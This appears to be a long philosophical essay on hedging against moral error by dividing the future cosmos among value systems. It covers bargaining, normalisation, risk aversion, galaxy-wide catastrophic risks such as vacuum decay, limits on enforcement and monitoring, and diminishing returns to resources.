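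The same problem would arise if people used the theory to allocate galaxies, since they could consider each galaxy separately or all of them at once. Kaczmarek and colleagues reply that a person should consider together all the decisions she can make together. Jenny can easily make both decisions at once, so she should accept the compromise. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively concluded in 2019 that bargaining was inferior to at least one version of maximising. In the version published in 2024, which Kaczmarek and colleagues quote, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt considered bargaining neither obviously superior nor clearly inferior to maximising.

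### When a compromise beats a split

Zanetti describes a choice between three options, with equal credence in two theories.

| Option | Value on the first theory | Value on the second theory | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| B | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| C | 0 | 100 | 50 |

If value is linear in resources, spending half on A and half on C would yield 50 whichever theory is correct. The compromise, B, would yield 80 either way. Both have zero variance, but B is much better.

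Philosophers call this a Jackson case, after Frank Jackson. The person should choose an option that she knows isn't the best, because every other option would be reckless. In the standard example, 100 miners are trapped in one of two shafts, and a rescuer doesn't know which. If she blocks the miners' shaft against a flood, all of them live, and if she blocks the other shaft, all of them die. If she blocks neither, ten die. She should block neither, although she is certain that blocking one of the shafts would be better.

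So a risk-neutral person can choose the cautious option, provided that it has the higher expected value. If B were worth 45 on both theories, it would still be safe, but she would choose A or C.

Jackson cases are awkward for Proportionality because no theory ranks B first. If each theory's share goes to its favourite option, B gets nothing. In a starker case from Kaczmarek and colleagues, ten giraffes are trapped in one mineshaft and twenty canaries in another. Someone can use her bricks to block either shaft, which saves all the animals in it and drowns the others. If she blocks neither, six giraffes and twelve canaries survive. If she partly blocks both, all the animals die. On one theory, a canary's life is worth as much as a giraffe's, and on the other it is worth a quarter as much. If she divided her bricks between the shafts according to her credences in the two theories, she would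 achieve the worst possible result on both.

Their answer is to let the imaginary representatives of the two theories bargain. If the representatives couldn't agree, a fair lottery would decide which shaft to block. That lottery has an expected value of 15 giraffe lives on the equal-worth theory and 7.5 on the other. Blocking neither shaft is worth 18 on the first theory and 9 on the second, so both representatives accept it. (The paper gives 16 and 8, which doesn't match the number of survivors, but both representatives would still accept.) In Zanetti's case, the representatives would likewise give up a split worth 50 to each for a compromise worth 80.

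With this amendment, Jackson cases no longer count against splitting, but they don't favour bargaining over maximising either. In a similar example from Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, the compromise is worth 0.7 on each of two theories, and each theory's favourite option is worth 1 on that theory and 0 on the other. Nash bargaining selects the compromise whenever the credence in the first theory is between 0.3 and 0.7. Maximising does too, if the values are on a common scale. The two methods differ outside that range. At a credence of 0.8, maximising selects the first theory's favourite, while Nash bargaining moves only a third of the way from the compromise to that option.

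A divided future could therefore be worse than one in which everybody adopted the same compromise. If some way of using galaxies achieved 80% of the value possible on each of two opposed views, using every galaxy that way would be better than giving half to each view, and no riskier. Such a use is hard to think of if galaxies should be filled with digital minds on one view and left untouched on the other, but one may well exist for views that are closer together.

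### Putting moral views on one scale

The safest division depends on how large a unit of value on one view is compared with a unit on another. Suppose two views each control half the cosmos, and using the whole cosmos as the correct view recommends would be worth 1. The outcome is then worth 0.5 whichever view is correct, so the variance is zero. But if ten times as much is at stake on the second view, the same division is worth 0.5 if the first view is correct and 5 if the second is. The first view would need ten elevenths of the cosmos to make the outcome equally good in both cases.

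The safest division thus gives nearly everything to the view on which less is at stake. A risk-neutral person would instead give everything to the other view if her credence in it were above one in eleven.

Both of these answers depend on a common scale, which is hard to find. Utilitarians count every gain in wellbeing equally, while prioritarians give more weight to gains for people who are worse off. Both think that saving two people in identical circumstances is twice as good as saving one. But MacAskill and colleagues show that the value of saving one life can't serve as a common unit, because the exchange rate between the theories would depend on whose life we used to set it. Suppose the prioritarian value of a life is the square root of its length, and a drug would give someone nine more years. If she has already lived 16 years, the gain is 9 on the utilitarian theory and 1 on the prioritarian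 theory (the square root of 25 minus the square root of 16), so one prioritarian unit equals 9 utilitarian units. If she has already lived 64 years, the prioritarian gain is only about 0.54, so one prioritarian unit equals about 16.5 utilitarian units.

Philosophers have also proposed setting the scale from the overall shape of each view's values, a procedure called normalisation. Three versions matter here.

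Range normalisation, which the philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed, treats the best available option as equally good on every view and the worst as equally bad. Lockhart compares it to counting every voter's ballot equally, however strongly the voter feels. Its results can depend on options that nobody would choose. In an example from Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, a grant-maker is unsure whether animals have moral status. He can fund cash transfers to poor people, leaflets promoting veganism, or the eradication of a disease that harms people and some animals. With equal credences and the figures in the example, range normalisation favours eradicating the disease. Then someone applies for a grant to inject rats with random chemicals, which would be terrible if animals matter. This widens the range of values on the view that animals matter, so the differences between the other options on that view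 count for less, and cash transfers come out ahead. Tarsney points out in *Intertheoretic Value Comparison* that, because the scale also changes from one decision to the next, a person may knowingly follow a plan that is worse than another on every theory she takes seriously.

Best-to-zero normalisation sets an empty or worthless cosmos at 0 and the best achievable cosmos at 1 on every view, but does not fix the value of the worst. The earlier model of three views used this scale implicitly, because the value of the future was the share that the correct view controlled. The choice of scale matters once the future can be worse than nothing. Suppose that the worst possible cosmos is worth 0 on one view and −9 on another because of the suffering in it. Best-to-zero normalisation keeps these numbers. Range normalisation divides differences in value on the second view by ten, so the best cosmos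 on that view is worth only 0.1 more than an empty one.

Variance normalisation, which MacAskill and colleagues defend, rescales each view's values so that their variance across all the options is the same for every view. (This variance is the spread among different options on one view, whereas a hedge reduces the spread among different views for one option.) They argue that this is the only method that gives incomparable theories equal say, meaning influence in proportion to credence alone. But it gives extra weight to fussy views, on which few options are valuable. Suppose there are a hundred ways to use a galaxy. On a fussy view, one use is worth 1 and the rest are worth 0, while on an easygoing view half are worth 1 and half are worth 0. The standard deviation is about 0.1 on the fussy view and 0.5 on the easygoing one, so equalising them makes the best use of a galaxy five times as valuable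 on the fussy view.

Zanetti suggests treating these methods as rival scientific models and preferring options that do reasonably well under several of them. This caution guards against choosing the wrong scale, which is a different danger from pursuing the wrong values.

Some philosophers reject moral hedging altogether. Nissan-Rozen (2015), in *Against Moral Hedging*, gives a counterexample to maximising expected moral value and to a wider family of rules. He suggests that these rules fail because they assume that value can be meaningfully compared between moral theories, which he thinks is false. MacAskill and colleagues reply that his argument relies on a dominance principle that a person should reject if she is unsure how much risk morality allows. Even if their reply defeats the counterexample, it doesn't explain where comparisons of value between theories come from.

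Tarsney tries to show this for some cases. Suppose Clara has 60% credence that only pleasure is good in itself and 40% credence that both pleasure and beauty are. If both theories treat pleasure in the same way, a unit of pleasure can serve as the common unit. One plan for a galaxy would produce 100 units of pleasure. Another would produce 70 units of pleasure, plus beauty worth 90 more units if beauty matters. Clara should choose the second plan because its expected value is 70 + 0.4 × 90 = 106, and this calculation seems no more mysterious than one for an ordinary bet.

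Tarsney calls a group of theories with enough in common a comparability class, and concedes that such classes may be few and small. A theory that absolutely forbids killing, for example, may share no unit with utilitarianism. But he argues that this is no reason to stop comparing theories that do share one, just as investors needn't stop calculating returns because some people can't weigh patriotism against family. Clara could still have trouble comparing her theories if, for example, she thought that pleasure had a robust, objective value only if it was the sole good, because the value of a unit of pleasure might then differ between them.

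In his dissertation, *Rationality and Moral Risk*, Tarsney (2017) argues that people are sometimes rationally required to hedge, by which he means taking into account how much is at stake on each theory as well as how likely it is to be correct. Maximising expected choiceworthiness counts as hedging in this sense, even when it gives everything to one cause. His defence of hedging therefore makes variance measurable, at least among related views, but gives no one a reason to reduce it.

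### Aversion to risk in final outcomes

The most direct reason to care about variance is that gambling with enormous stakes seems reckless. Zhao's *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value* describes an official choosing between two responses to a disease that has infected 1,000 people. One has a 50% chance of saving all of them and otherwise saves nobody. The other will certainly save 400. Many people would choose to save the 400, although the gamble saves 500 on average. Diminishing returns could explain this choice only if the thousandth life saved were worth less than the first.

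Zhao accepts that these reactions are common but gives them little weight. A preference that reverses with the wording is weak evidence about what matters, and in experiments by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, most people preferred the safe treatment when the researchers described the results as lives saved, but the risky one when they described the same results as deaths.

Zhao's own argument against moral risk aversion concerns the long run. If officials faced a hundred independent decisions like this one and always took the gamble, the chance that they would save no more lives than by always playing safe would be only about 2.8%. As the number of decisions grows, the expected total advantage of gambling grows in proportion, while the standard deviation grows only with its square root. All but extraordinarily risk-averse people would therefore want everyone to follow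 the policy with the higher expected value. Zhao thinks each person should then act on that policy, even in a single decision where she would rather play safe.

The argument is persuasive for disease control, but it doesn't carry over to dividing the cosmos. It requires the risks to be independent, and Zhao points out that moral risks aren't. If an official is wrong about which moral theory is correct, she is wrong in every decision she makes. The argument also fails if one decision matters more than all the others put together, and allocating billions of galaxies is a clear example. Moral risk aversion could therefore still be right in the cosmic case, though this doesn't show that it is.

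The philosopher Lara Buchak's risk-weighted theory allows a person to be risk-averse about final outcomes even when value is linear. She starts with the value of the worst possible outcome, then adds each possible improvement multiplied by a weight that depends on her chance of doing at least that well. If the weight equals that probability, the result is ordinary expected value. A cautious person uses smaller weights, such as the square of the probability, so that a 50% chance of an improvement adds only a quarter of the improvement's value.

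The three views in which the observer has credences of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 illustrate the effect. If she divides the cosmos in those proportions, the worst outcome is worth 0.2, and she has an 80% chance of at least 0.3 and a 50% chance of 0.5. Squaring these two probabilities gives the division a value of 0.2 + 0.64 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.314. The table compares this with a milder weighting, which raises the probability to the power 1.2.

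| Arrangement | Risk-neutral | Mildly risk-averse (power 1.2) | Strongly risk-averse (power 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything to the likeliest view | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.25 |
| Winner takes all, with odds of 50%, 30% and 20% | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.14 |
| Shares of 50%, 30% and 20% | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.31 |
| Equal shares | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

Even slight risk aversion favours the proportional division over the contest, because they have the same expected value. It takes much more risk aversion to favour division over giving everything to the most likely view. With these credences, the power has to be above roughly 1.6. So the case for dividing depends on the alternative as well as on how much risk aversion is reasonable.

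Unlike Nash bargaining, this theory distinguishes between splitting the cosmos and tossing a coin for it. It also limits the influence of improbable views with enormous stakes. Zanetti describes an option that is worth 9,999 on a theory with 1% credence and nothing on any other. Its expected value is just under 100, which beats the 99 of an option worth 100 on two theories with a combined credence of 99%. Squaring the probabilities makes the first option worth about 1 and the second about 98. MacAskill and colleagues assume risk neutrality in their book, but say they would apply Buchak's theory to moral uncertainty if it turned out to be the right approach to ordinary uncertainty.

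Risk-weighting also violates Independence, but it faces a more troubling objection. Suppose that dividing the cosmos wasted 1% of every share. The first group would then get 49.5% for certain instead of a 50% chance of everything. If that group considers half the cosmos for certain as good as a 50% chance of the whole, it should consider the contest better. The same is true for the other two groups. Yet an observer who squares her probabilities values the division at 0.311 and the contest at 0.144, so to avoid risk she chooses the arrangement that is worse on every moral view she takes seriously.

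She could answer that a moral view determines how good each outcome is, and that how much risk to take is a separate question. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt rule out this answer by deriving each theory's values from how it ranks gambles, so those values already include any caution the theory supports. They think this is arguably the most natural way to assign the numbers, but acknowledge that other numbers would fit a ranking of risk-free outcomes equally well. If she accepts their approach and still wants to give something up for a safer future, she has to deny that value is linear on at least one of the views.

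## The case that each added value system is another chance of total disaster

In the models so far, a group with mistaken values wastes only its own share of the cosmos, so the harm is contained. If all harm is contained and every value system is equally likely to be good, a risk-neutral person has no objection to division. She would object if one group could also destroy or spoil everyone else's share, because each added value system would be another chance that somebody causes this uncontained harm.

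### How small risks add up

Suppose each of *n* value systems has a probability *d* of causing a disaster that ruins everything. Each avoids doing so with probability 1 − *d*. If the risks are independent, all of them avoid it with probability (1 − *d*)^*n*, so

chance of at least one disaster = 1 − (1 − d)^n.

If *d* is one in a million, the risk of disaster is 0.01% with a hundred value systems, about 1% with 10,000, and 63% with a million. With ten million, disaster is practically certain.

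The size of a group's share matters much less here than in a portfolio. A group with 1% of the cosmos can waste only that 1%, but if its share gives it the means to cause uncontained harm, it can ruin the other 99% as well. Dividing the cosmos into thousands of small, equal shares would therefore be an excellent hedge against moral error but could also be extremely dangerous.

Jordan Stone's *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* (2025) applies this reasoning to star systems and adds the passage of time. If *d* is the risk per century, the exponent becomes *n* multiplied by the number of centuries, so at any constant risk the chance of disaster eventually approaches certainty. In a comment on Stone's post, Ord notes that if people settled 100 billion star systems, the galaxy would face 100 billion centuries' worth of this risk every century. Keeping the galaxy's risk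 at 1% per century would require each system's risk to be one in ten trillion, and Ord is unsure whether that is possible.

Disaster isn't inevitable if the risk falls fast enough. If the galaxy's risk started at 1% per century and halved every century, the total over all time would be less than 2%. But in a growing civilisation, each system's risk would have to fall faster than the number of systems rose.

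One value system could also govern many star systems. Ord suspects that risk depends on the number of independently governed systems rather than on population, because a well-governed system can restrain its most reckless citizens. By the same reasoning, a value system that governed a billion stars well might add little more risk than one that governed a single star, so a future divided among a hundred such value systems could be far safer than one with 100 billion independent settlements. But Ord thinks part of the risk of accidents grows with the number of settlements however well they cooperate, so even a future with a single value system would face some of the danger.

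### Dangers that could spread across a galaxy

In a 2015 blog post on threats to spacefaring civilisations, the science fiction writer Charles Stross described how a malicious civilisation could sterilise the galaxy. As The Week's *Destroy all life in the galaxy with this one weird trick* summarises it, somebody builds a von Neumann probe, a spacecraft that can repair and copy itself. At each star it reaches, the probe turns the local planets into a huge network of solar-powered computers, which searches nearby stars for signs of life. In Stross's version, the probes also build powerful lasers and fire them at any planet that shows signs of technology. Stross commented that "it only has to happen once", so a single malicious civilisation would be enough.

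Stone extends this to ten threats that could end a civilisation of any size. The table gives his guesses for the five that an actor within the civilisation could most plausibly set off.

| Danger | Chance that it is possible | Chance that it would end a galactic civilisation if it began |
|---|---|---|
| Self-replicating machines | 100% | 75% |
| Artificial superintelligence | 100% | 80% |
| Vacuum decay | 50% | 100% |
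| Strange matter | 20% | 80% |
| Changes to fundamental physics | 10% | 100% |

Strange matter is a hypothetical substance that might convert ordinary matter into more of itself on contact. Stone thinks the most likely motive for starting any of these disasters is mercy, since someone might want to end immense suffering across the galaxy. *Vacuum Decay*, a forum post about a survey of physicists, adds glory and military threats as possible motives.

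If the guesses in the table were independent, they would imply a 98% chance that at least one of the five dangers is both possible and deadly. Stone has since become less confident. In *What to do in a vulnerable universe* (2026), he gives a 20% to 70% chance, "depending on the day", that such dangers are real and could destroy a galactic civilisation.

He also seems to have changed his mind about war. In 2025 he expected attackers to win any conflict between star systems, because a self-replicating probe could study a system's defences and redesign itself to defeat them. By 2026 he thought that fundamental physics would probably favour defenders, as MacAskill and Assadi had suggested. Lukas Finnveden had argued in a comment on the 2025 post that Stross's probes kill civilisations before they develop advanced technology, whereas an advanced civilisation could find and destroy the probes'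 weapons before they became too strong. Finnveden also noted that a distant attacker must concentrate its energy on a tiny area, so a target could protect itself by moving unpredictably. A commenter on *Space settlement and the time of perils* cites an estimate that lasers work only up to about one light second against targets that can react, which is less than the distance from the Earth to the Moon.

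These replies considerably weaken the case for worrying about machines and weapons, but they don't address dangers that nobody can resist, of which vacuum decay is the clearest example.

### Could anyone trigger vacuum decay?

Physicists use "vacuum" to mean a minimum-energy state of the fields that fill space. Ours may be only a local minimum, like a hollow partway down a hillside with a deeper valley below. If so, it is metastable, meaning it can last for an extremely long time but could decay. *Destroying the universe*, a post on the physics, compares this decay to bubbles forming in a fizzy drink. A bubble of the deeper vacuum would shrink away if it were too small, but above a critical size it would grow at nearly the speed of light and destroy everything it reached.

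Such a bubble could form by chance, though this is extremely unlikely even over cosmological timescales. *A Quantum Bubble Could End Reality as We Know It* (Lee, 2026) describes a study suggesting that vacuum decay may be less likely than physicists had feared. Spontaneous decay would threaten single-view and divided futures alike, so the case against division depends more on whether somebody could cause the decay.

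Stone, Saleh and colleagues (2025), in *The Probability of Vacuum Metastability and Artificial Vacuum Decay*, identified 105 researchers with relevant expertise and received answers from 20. On average, these 20 gave a 45.6% probability that our vacuum is metastable. Assuming that it is, they gave an average probability of 18.8% that arbitrarily advanced technology could reliably trigger its decay. (The individual answers described in the paper imply an average of at least 25%.)

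The answers behind this average were sharply split, with eleven respondents answering 0% and five answering 90% or more. Some of the eleven argued that natural processes would already have triggered the decay if anything could, because the universe began in an extremely hot, dense state and has existed for over 13 billion years. The five argued that a determined civilisation with unlimited technology could do anything the laws of physics allow.

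The best-understood possible source of vacuum instability is the Higgs field, which gives particles their mass. Strumia (2023) calculates in *Triggering Higgs vacuum decay* that triggering its decay would take about 1,000 Higgs particles at once. Cosmic rays have probably collided at very high energies many times, but only a few particles at a time. So the universe's survival of these collisions doesn't show that a machine designed to bring a thousand particles together would be safe.

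Finnveden gives a counterexample to the other argument. Physicists can describe a black hole with a mass of 10^100 kilograms, but nobody could build one, because the observable universe contains only about 10^53 kilograms. A lower-energy vacuum might likewise be possible but unreachable.

*Destroying the universe* estimates that a bubble capable of triggering vacuum decay would need less than a kilojoule of energy, but that the particles would have to converge in a shell so precisely arranged that even a very advanced civilisation probably couldn't produce it. Tiny black holes might also trigger it, but making one with existing methods would require an accelerator almost as long as the radius of the Milky Way. The post puts the chance that a galactic civilisation could deliberately trigger vacuum decay at about 25%. More than half of this comes from possible instabilities in quantum gravity,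 which physicists barely understand.

If *q* is the credence that uncontained harm is possible at all, the formula becomes

chance of disaster = q × [1 − (1 − d)^n].

With *q* at 0.25 and *d* at one in a million, a million value systems carry a risk of about 16% instead of 63%. Adding more value systems can't raise the risk above 25%. The risk could still outweigh the benefits of a hedge, particularly for a risk-neutral person.

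Michael St Jules made a similar point in a comment. People don't know whether the coin they keep tossing can come up tails or has heads on both sides, and each head should make them more confident that it has two heads. Stone replied that a civilisation would still have to distinguish a two-headed coin from one that comes up heads 99.9999999% of the time, and he doesn't see how it could. If a coin that rarely comes up tails is possible, a long run of heads is weak evidence of permanent safety.

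### Why spreading out helps at first

People often recommend space settlement as protection against extinction. An asteroid that hits one planet leaves the others unharmed, and their inhabitants can resettle the one that was hit. Ord combined this benefit with the danger of harm that spreads to every planet in a simple model, also posted as a comment. In each century of the model, every planet has a 10% chance of destroying itself and a one-in-a-million chance of destroying all the planets. Civilisation ends if every planet destroys itself in the same century or if any single planet destroys them all.

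| Number of planets | Chance that each destroys itself | Chance that one destroys them all | Total risk per century |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.0001% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 0.0002% | 1% |
| 6 | 0.0001% | 0.0006% | 0.0007% |
| 10,000 | almost zero | 1% | 1% |
| 100,000 | almost zero | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| 1,000,000 | almost zero | 63% | 63% |

In Ord's example, the risk is lowest with six planets. A civilisation with 10,000 planets is about as insecure as one with two, and one with 100,000 has lost nearly all the protection it gained by spreading beyond its first planet. Ord chose the numbers behind the example arbitrarily, so six itself has no significance. But as the number of planets grows, additional backups soon add almost no protection, while the danger from reckless or malicious actors keeps increasing.

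Some dangers would reach further than a local accident but not as far as vacuum decay. A hostile AI or a destructive ideology, for example, could spread between planets by radio. *Space settlement and the time of perils* points out that such a danger spreads only if someone receives the transmission. Some settlers may leave because they want nothing to do with everyone else, and they could refuse all contact. If there were enough settlements, a small minority of isolated ones could preserve a large future. This is a good reason to want diversity, since a single outlook might never produce settlers who want isolation. But a bubble of vacuum decay would destroy the isolated settlements along with the rest.

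### Trying to outrun the disaster

Settlers might escape by travelling fast enough. Jelle Donders suggested that probes leaving in opposite directions at nearly the speed of light would separate at almost twice that speed, so no single disaster could reach them all. Dan Keys, another commenter, pointed out that velocities don't simply add in special relativity. Two probes that each leave their starting point at 70% of the speed of light move apart at only about 94% of it, so a signal or a bubble could still pass from one to the other. The expansion of the universe will isolate our local group of galaxies, but only after 100 to 150 billion years. Donders conceded that until then, civilisation might survive only as a thin shell that keeps moving outwards, ahead of the destruction.

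*Destroying the universe* models settlers who spread from our galaxy at the speed of light and have some chance of triggering vacuum decay in each galaxy as soon as they reach it. A bubble of vacuum decay that starts behind the frontier never catches up with it. If the expected number of such disasters within reach is large, the model implies that the fraction of galaxies that survive is roughly 12 divided by that number. A thousand expected disasters would leave about 1.2% of the galaxies, which could still hold an enormous civilisation.

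These are very favourable conditions. Slower settlers survive in significant numbers only if their lead over the bubbles is long enough to make up for their speed. Otherwise the bubbles catch the frontier, and the surviving fraction falls exponentially with the number of disasters. Since some settlers might escape, even vacuum decay might not destroy everything, but it would still destroy most of what a divided future was meant to protect.

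### Powerful, divergent and abundant

Stone's 2026 post is more hopeful than his first. He argues that disaster becomes inevitable only when actors are powerful enough to cause it, divergent in their values and actions, and abundant across space, and that removing any one of these conditions reduces the danger. He also expects some intermediate number of independent colonies to be safest, with enough that one computer virus or infrastructure failure can't cripple everyone, but few enough to coordinate or monitor each other. He doesn't name a number because it depends on which dangers are real and how quickly isolated colonies' values would diverge.

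Divergence is the hardest condition to give up in a divided future, because hedging against moral error requires groups to pursue different values. If every star system ran the same AI with the same goals, the systems would all be safe or all be dangerous, and they would probably share the same moral mistakes. But groups could disagree about almost everything and still agree not to destroy the universe. Stone considers this convergence one of the best reasons to be less alarmed. Civilisations might reach it through moral insight, shared incentives, or advice from similar AI systems.

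*Science Fiction and the Probe* recounts an early argument of this kind by Carl Sagan and William Newman, who thought self-reproducing probes would be too dangerous to build because they would threaten their makers as well as everyone else. This is a convincing reason for nearly any civilisation to hold back, but the argument works only if every capable civilisation does so. Even if 99.9999% of a million civilisations held back, that would leave one that did not. The danger to themselves would also not deter someone who wanted to end all suffering, including their own.

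Limiting power would interfere less with the hedge. Stone suggests that if triggering a disaster took the energy of a thousand stars, no group should control that many. Several groups might still pool their resources, so any limit would also have to cover joint projects. Nor would a limit protect against a danger that needed little energy, such as an idea that could topple any civilisation that heard it.

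Ord suggests ways to reduce abundance without leaving the galaxies empty: settlements with no people, settlements whose people live well with simple technology, and virtual worlds whose inhabitants can't affect anything outside. Such limits could sacrifice much more on some moral views than on others. A group that wants to create happy digital minds would lose little by accepting them, but one that values exploration or independence might lose much of what it wanted its galaxies for.

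### Law, monitoring and early promises

The most common reply to Stone's first post was that people would prevent these disasters. A commenter called Buck proposed sending AI monitors with the settlers to enforce the law. Finnveden expected very capable AI to arrive well before widespread settlement, which would leave plenty of time to find a solution. Stone replied that AI might speed up technology more than it improved judgement, and that settlers might leave before anyone was ready.

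The timing matters because distant settlements are hard to govern. A message travelling at the speed of light would take about 100,000 years to cross the galaxy, so nobody on Earth could respond in time to an emergency on the other side. The monitors would have to travel with the first settlers and act without waiting for instructions. In *Biting Evolution Bullets*, Robin Hanson imagines a stricter arrangement, in which a central government ensures for a million years that all colonists have nearly the same personality. Each colonist would prevent their neighbours, their descendants and even their own future selves from changing too much. This might work across enormous distances, but it would produce a future with only one value system.

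A promise not to build certain weapons or perform certain experiments would be much less demanding. Ord has long favoured a common constitution for all settlements, forbidding hostile acts and preparations for them. Groups could agree to such limits while they still lived in one solar system, where they could inspect each other's spacecraft and AI systems before departure. By Ord's earlier estimate of how quickly galaxies move out of reach, negotiating for a thousand years would lose only about one part in five million of the affectable universe, a small loss in exchange for even a slightly lower risk of disaster.

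Verification might be the harder part, because an inspector can check a spacecraft when it leaves but can't guarantee what its passengers' descendants will want in a million years. Monitors that can't change would be more reliable, but they couldn't respond to new discoveries in physics. If they could receive updates, anyone who gained control of the updates could take over. An agreement among human groups also wouldn't bind aliens, if there are any.

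### Would enforcement bring back the single point of failure?

Stone's original requirements for a government that could prevent every such disaster are extreme. It must spread at least as fast as civilisation, know every route to disaster, and be able to observe and stop anyone who starts down one. It must also be impossible to overthrow or evade. Stone admits that this is close to a description of God. No one could correct such a government if it went wrong, and the main purpose of dividing the future was to avoid depending on a single authority like this.

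A risk-neutral person can still compare the two dangers. Suppose an enforcer prevents every disaster the value systems might cause but has a 10% chance of ruining everything itself. Using the original formula, with *d* at one in a million, a million value systems have a 63% chance of disaster without the enforcer, so it is well worth having. With 10,000 value systems the chance is only 1%, so the enforcer is ten times as dangerous as the value systems it polices. If there is only a 25% chance that uncontained harm is possible, the risk from a million value systems falls to 16%, and the enforcer is only slightly better than nothing.

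How much of the hedge survives depends on what the enforcer can do. A ruler who decides how every galaxy is used can impose a moral mistake on all of them. An enforcer that only prevents people from triggering vacuum decay leaves each group free to pursue its own idea of the good. It is still a single point of failure for safety, but a moral error in its design wouldn't necessarily spread to every group.

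Jacob Watts proposed a limited system of this kind, which would watch for a few dangerous activities, immediately delete everything else it saw, and alert others instead of using force itself. Stone at first worried that someone could trigger vacuum decay before help arrived, but in his later post he thinks the system could probably detect an attempt long before anyone began building the equipment. That seems reasonable if the equipment is an accelerator the size of a galaxy, but less so if somebody finds a method that needs fewer resources.

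The enforcer of a limit on resources would need much more power, because it would have to be stronger than any group that broke the limit. Stone suggests that it could use its resources for "pre-defined moral goodness" when it wasn't enforcing the rules. But then the enforcer's fixed values would control more resources than any other value system. If its idea of goodness were wrong, much of the future would be wasted even if it never abused its power. A better hedge would give the enforcer no moral project of its own, or would divide its spare resources among the groups it protected.

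The groups could instead enforce the limit together, with many of them uniting against anyone who broke it. No single body could then seize control, but the arrangement would fail if enough groups decided the limit was foolish and combined their resources. Stone thinks this would probably happen often among billions of civilisations with different values. A narrow mandate also covers only the dangers its designers have thought of, and Stone assumes his list contains fewer than half of the real ones.

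## Does value level off as a share grows?

Most of the comparisons so far assumed that value grows in proportion to the size of a share, which gives a risk-neutral observer little reason to divide the cosmos. If returns diminish, dividing it can raise expected value as well as lower variance.

### How the shape of value changes the sums

Suppose an observer assigns a credence of 0.5 to each of two moral views, and only the share held by adherents of the correct view has any value. Giving everything to one view then has an expected value of 0.5, but the expected value of an even split depends on how value grows with the share *s*.

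| Value of a share | Even split | Everything to one view |
|---|---|---|
| √s | 0.71 | 0.5 |
| s | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| s² | 0.25 | 0.5 |

If value grows with the square root of a view's share, half the cosmos achieves about 71% of what the whole would, so an even split between two views secures that much whichever is correct. If value grows with the square of the share, half achieves only a quarter, so the observer should give everything to one view. MacAskill finds views with increasing returns very implausible, partly because they imply accepting a high risk of extinction for a chance to settle space slightly sooner. The serious disagreement is between linear value and diminishing returns.

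Diminishing returns also support the observer who preferred dividing the cosmos to a winner-takes-all contest, even if division wasted 1% of every share. When value was linear, her caution led her to an arrangement that was worse on every moral view. If value instead grows with the square root of a share, the group with a 50% chance of winning gets an average value of 0.5 from the contest and about 0.70 from its reduced share. The other two groups gain even more in proportion, so nobody has to be risk-averse to prefer division.

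### The best shares when some views are more credible

With credences of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and square-root value, the expected value of giving the three views shares *a*, *b* and *c* is

EV = 0.5√a + 0.3√b + 0.2√c.

The shares are best when moving a little from one view to another would gain nothing. An extra sliver of resources raises √a by 1/(2√a) per unit, so the best shares satisfy

0.5/√a = 0.3/√b = 0.2/√c.

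The square roots of the shares are therefore in the ratio 0.5 to 0.3 to 0.2, so the shares are in the ratio of the squared credences, 0.25 to 0.09 to 0.04. Dividing each by their sum, 0.38, gives shares of about 66%, 24% and 11%.

| Arrangement | Expected value if linear | Expected value if square root |
|---|---|---|
| Everything to the likeliest view | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Winner takes all, with odds of 50%, 30% and 20% | 0.38 | 0.38 |
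| Equal shares | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| Shares of 50%, 30% and 20% | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Shares of about 66%, 24% and 11% | 0.42 | 0.62 |

If value grows with the square root of a share, most of the gain comes from dividing the future at all, and equal shares do nearly as well as the optimal ones. This is reassuring because nobody is likely to control the shares precisely.

The square root makes value level off fairly quickly, however. If value is instead the share raised to the power 0.9, doubling a share raises its value by 87%. The best division then gives the likeliest view 99.4% of everything, and improves on giving it everything by less than a thousandth. Dividing in proportion to the credences beats a contest with the same odds whenever the power is below 1, so even slight diminishing returns are enough. It beats giving everything to the likeliest view only if the power is below about 0.7.

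### Views that need very little

The gains from dividing the future are largest when value levels off quickly on one view and not at all on another. MacAskill describes a future called common-sense utopia, in which a hundred billion people are alive at any time, all wonderfully happy and free to live almost as they like, on Earth or beyond it. War has ended, nature has recovered, and animals and digital minds suffer very little. Many people would consider this about as good as a future could be. But on total utilitarianism, which adds up everyone's wellbeing, even an ideal civilisation that filled the Milky Way would achieve only one part in 20 billion of the possible value.

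A moral view is satiable if a small share of resources is enough to achieve nearly all the value possible according to that view. Suppose a satiable view receives 1% of the cosmos, which is enough to achieve 99% of the possible value, and a linear view receives the rest of the cosmos. The future then achieves 99% of its possible value whichever view is correct. If we give the two views equal credence, an even split achieves about 75% in expectation, and giving everything to either view achieves only 50%.

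This arrangement can be worthwhile even if credence in the satiable view is low. If that credence is *p*, giving the view its 1% gains 0.99*p* and loses 0.01(1 − *p*) on the linear view, so it is worthwhile whenever *p* is above 1%. If the Milky Way alone would satisfy the satiable view, a credence of one in 20 billion is enough.

These thresholds depend on the assumption that the best possible future is equally valuable on both views. MacAskill objects to this assumption with an example from astronomy. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the affectable universe was more than a billion times larger than people had thought. On this assumption, someone who heard the news should have cut the weight she gave linear views to less than a billionth of what it had been in any choice about, say, saving a fixed number of lives, which seems absurd. Suppose instead that the discovery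 made the best future a billion times more valuable on the linear view. Giving up the Milky Way would then lose, on that view, about a twentieth as much value as is at stake in total on the satiable view. She should still give the satiable view its galaxy if her credence in it is above roughly 5%, but she should not give it 1% of the cosmos, which is 200 million galaxies.

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) proposes almost exactly this division, with a common-sense utopia in the Milky Way and total utilitarians in all the other accessible galaxies. Trade could lead to this division even if one of the groups were a small minority. People who care mainly about life near Earth would have little use for a galaxy billions of light years away, so they might trade away their claims to it for little in return.

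### Stratified utopia

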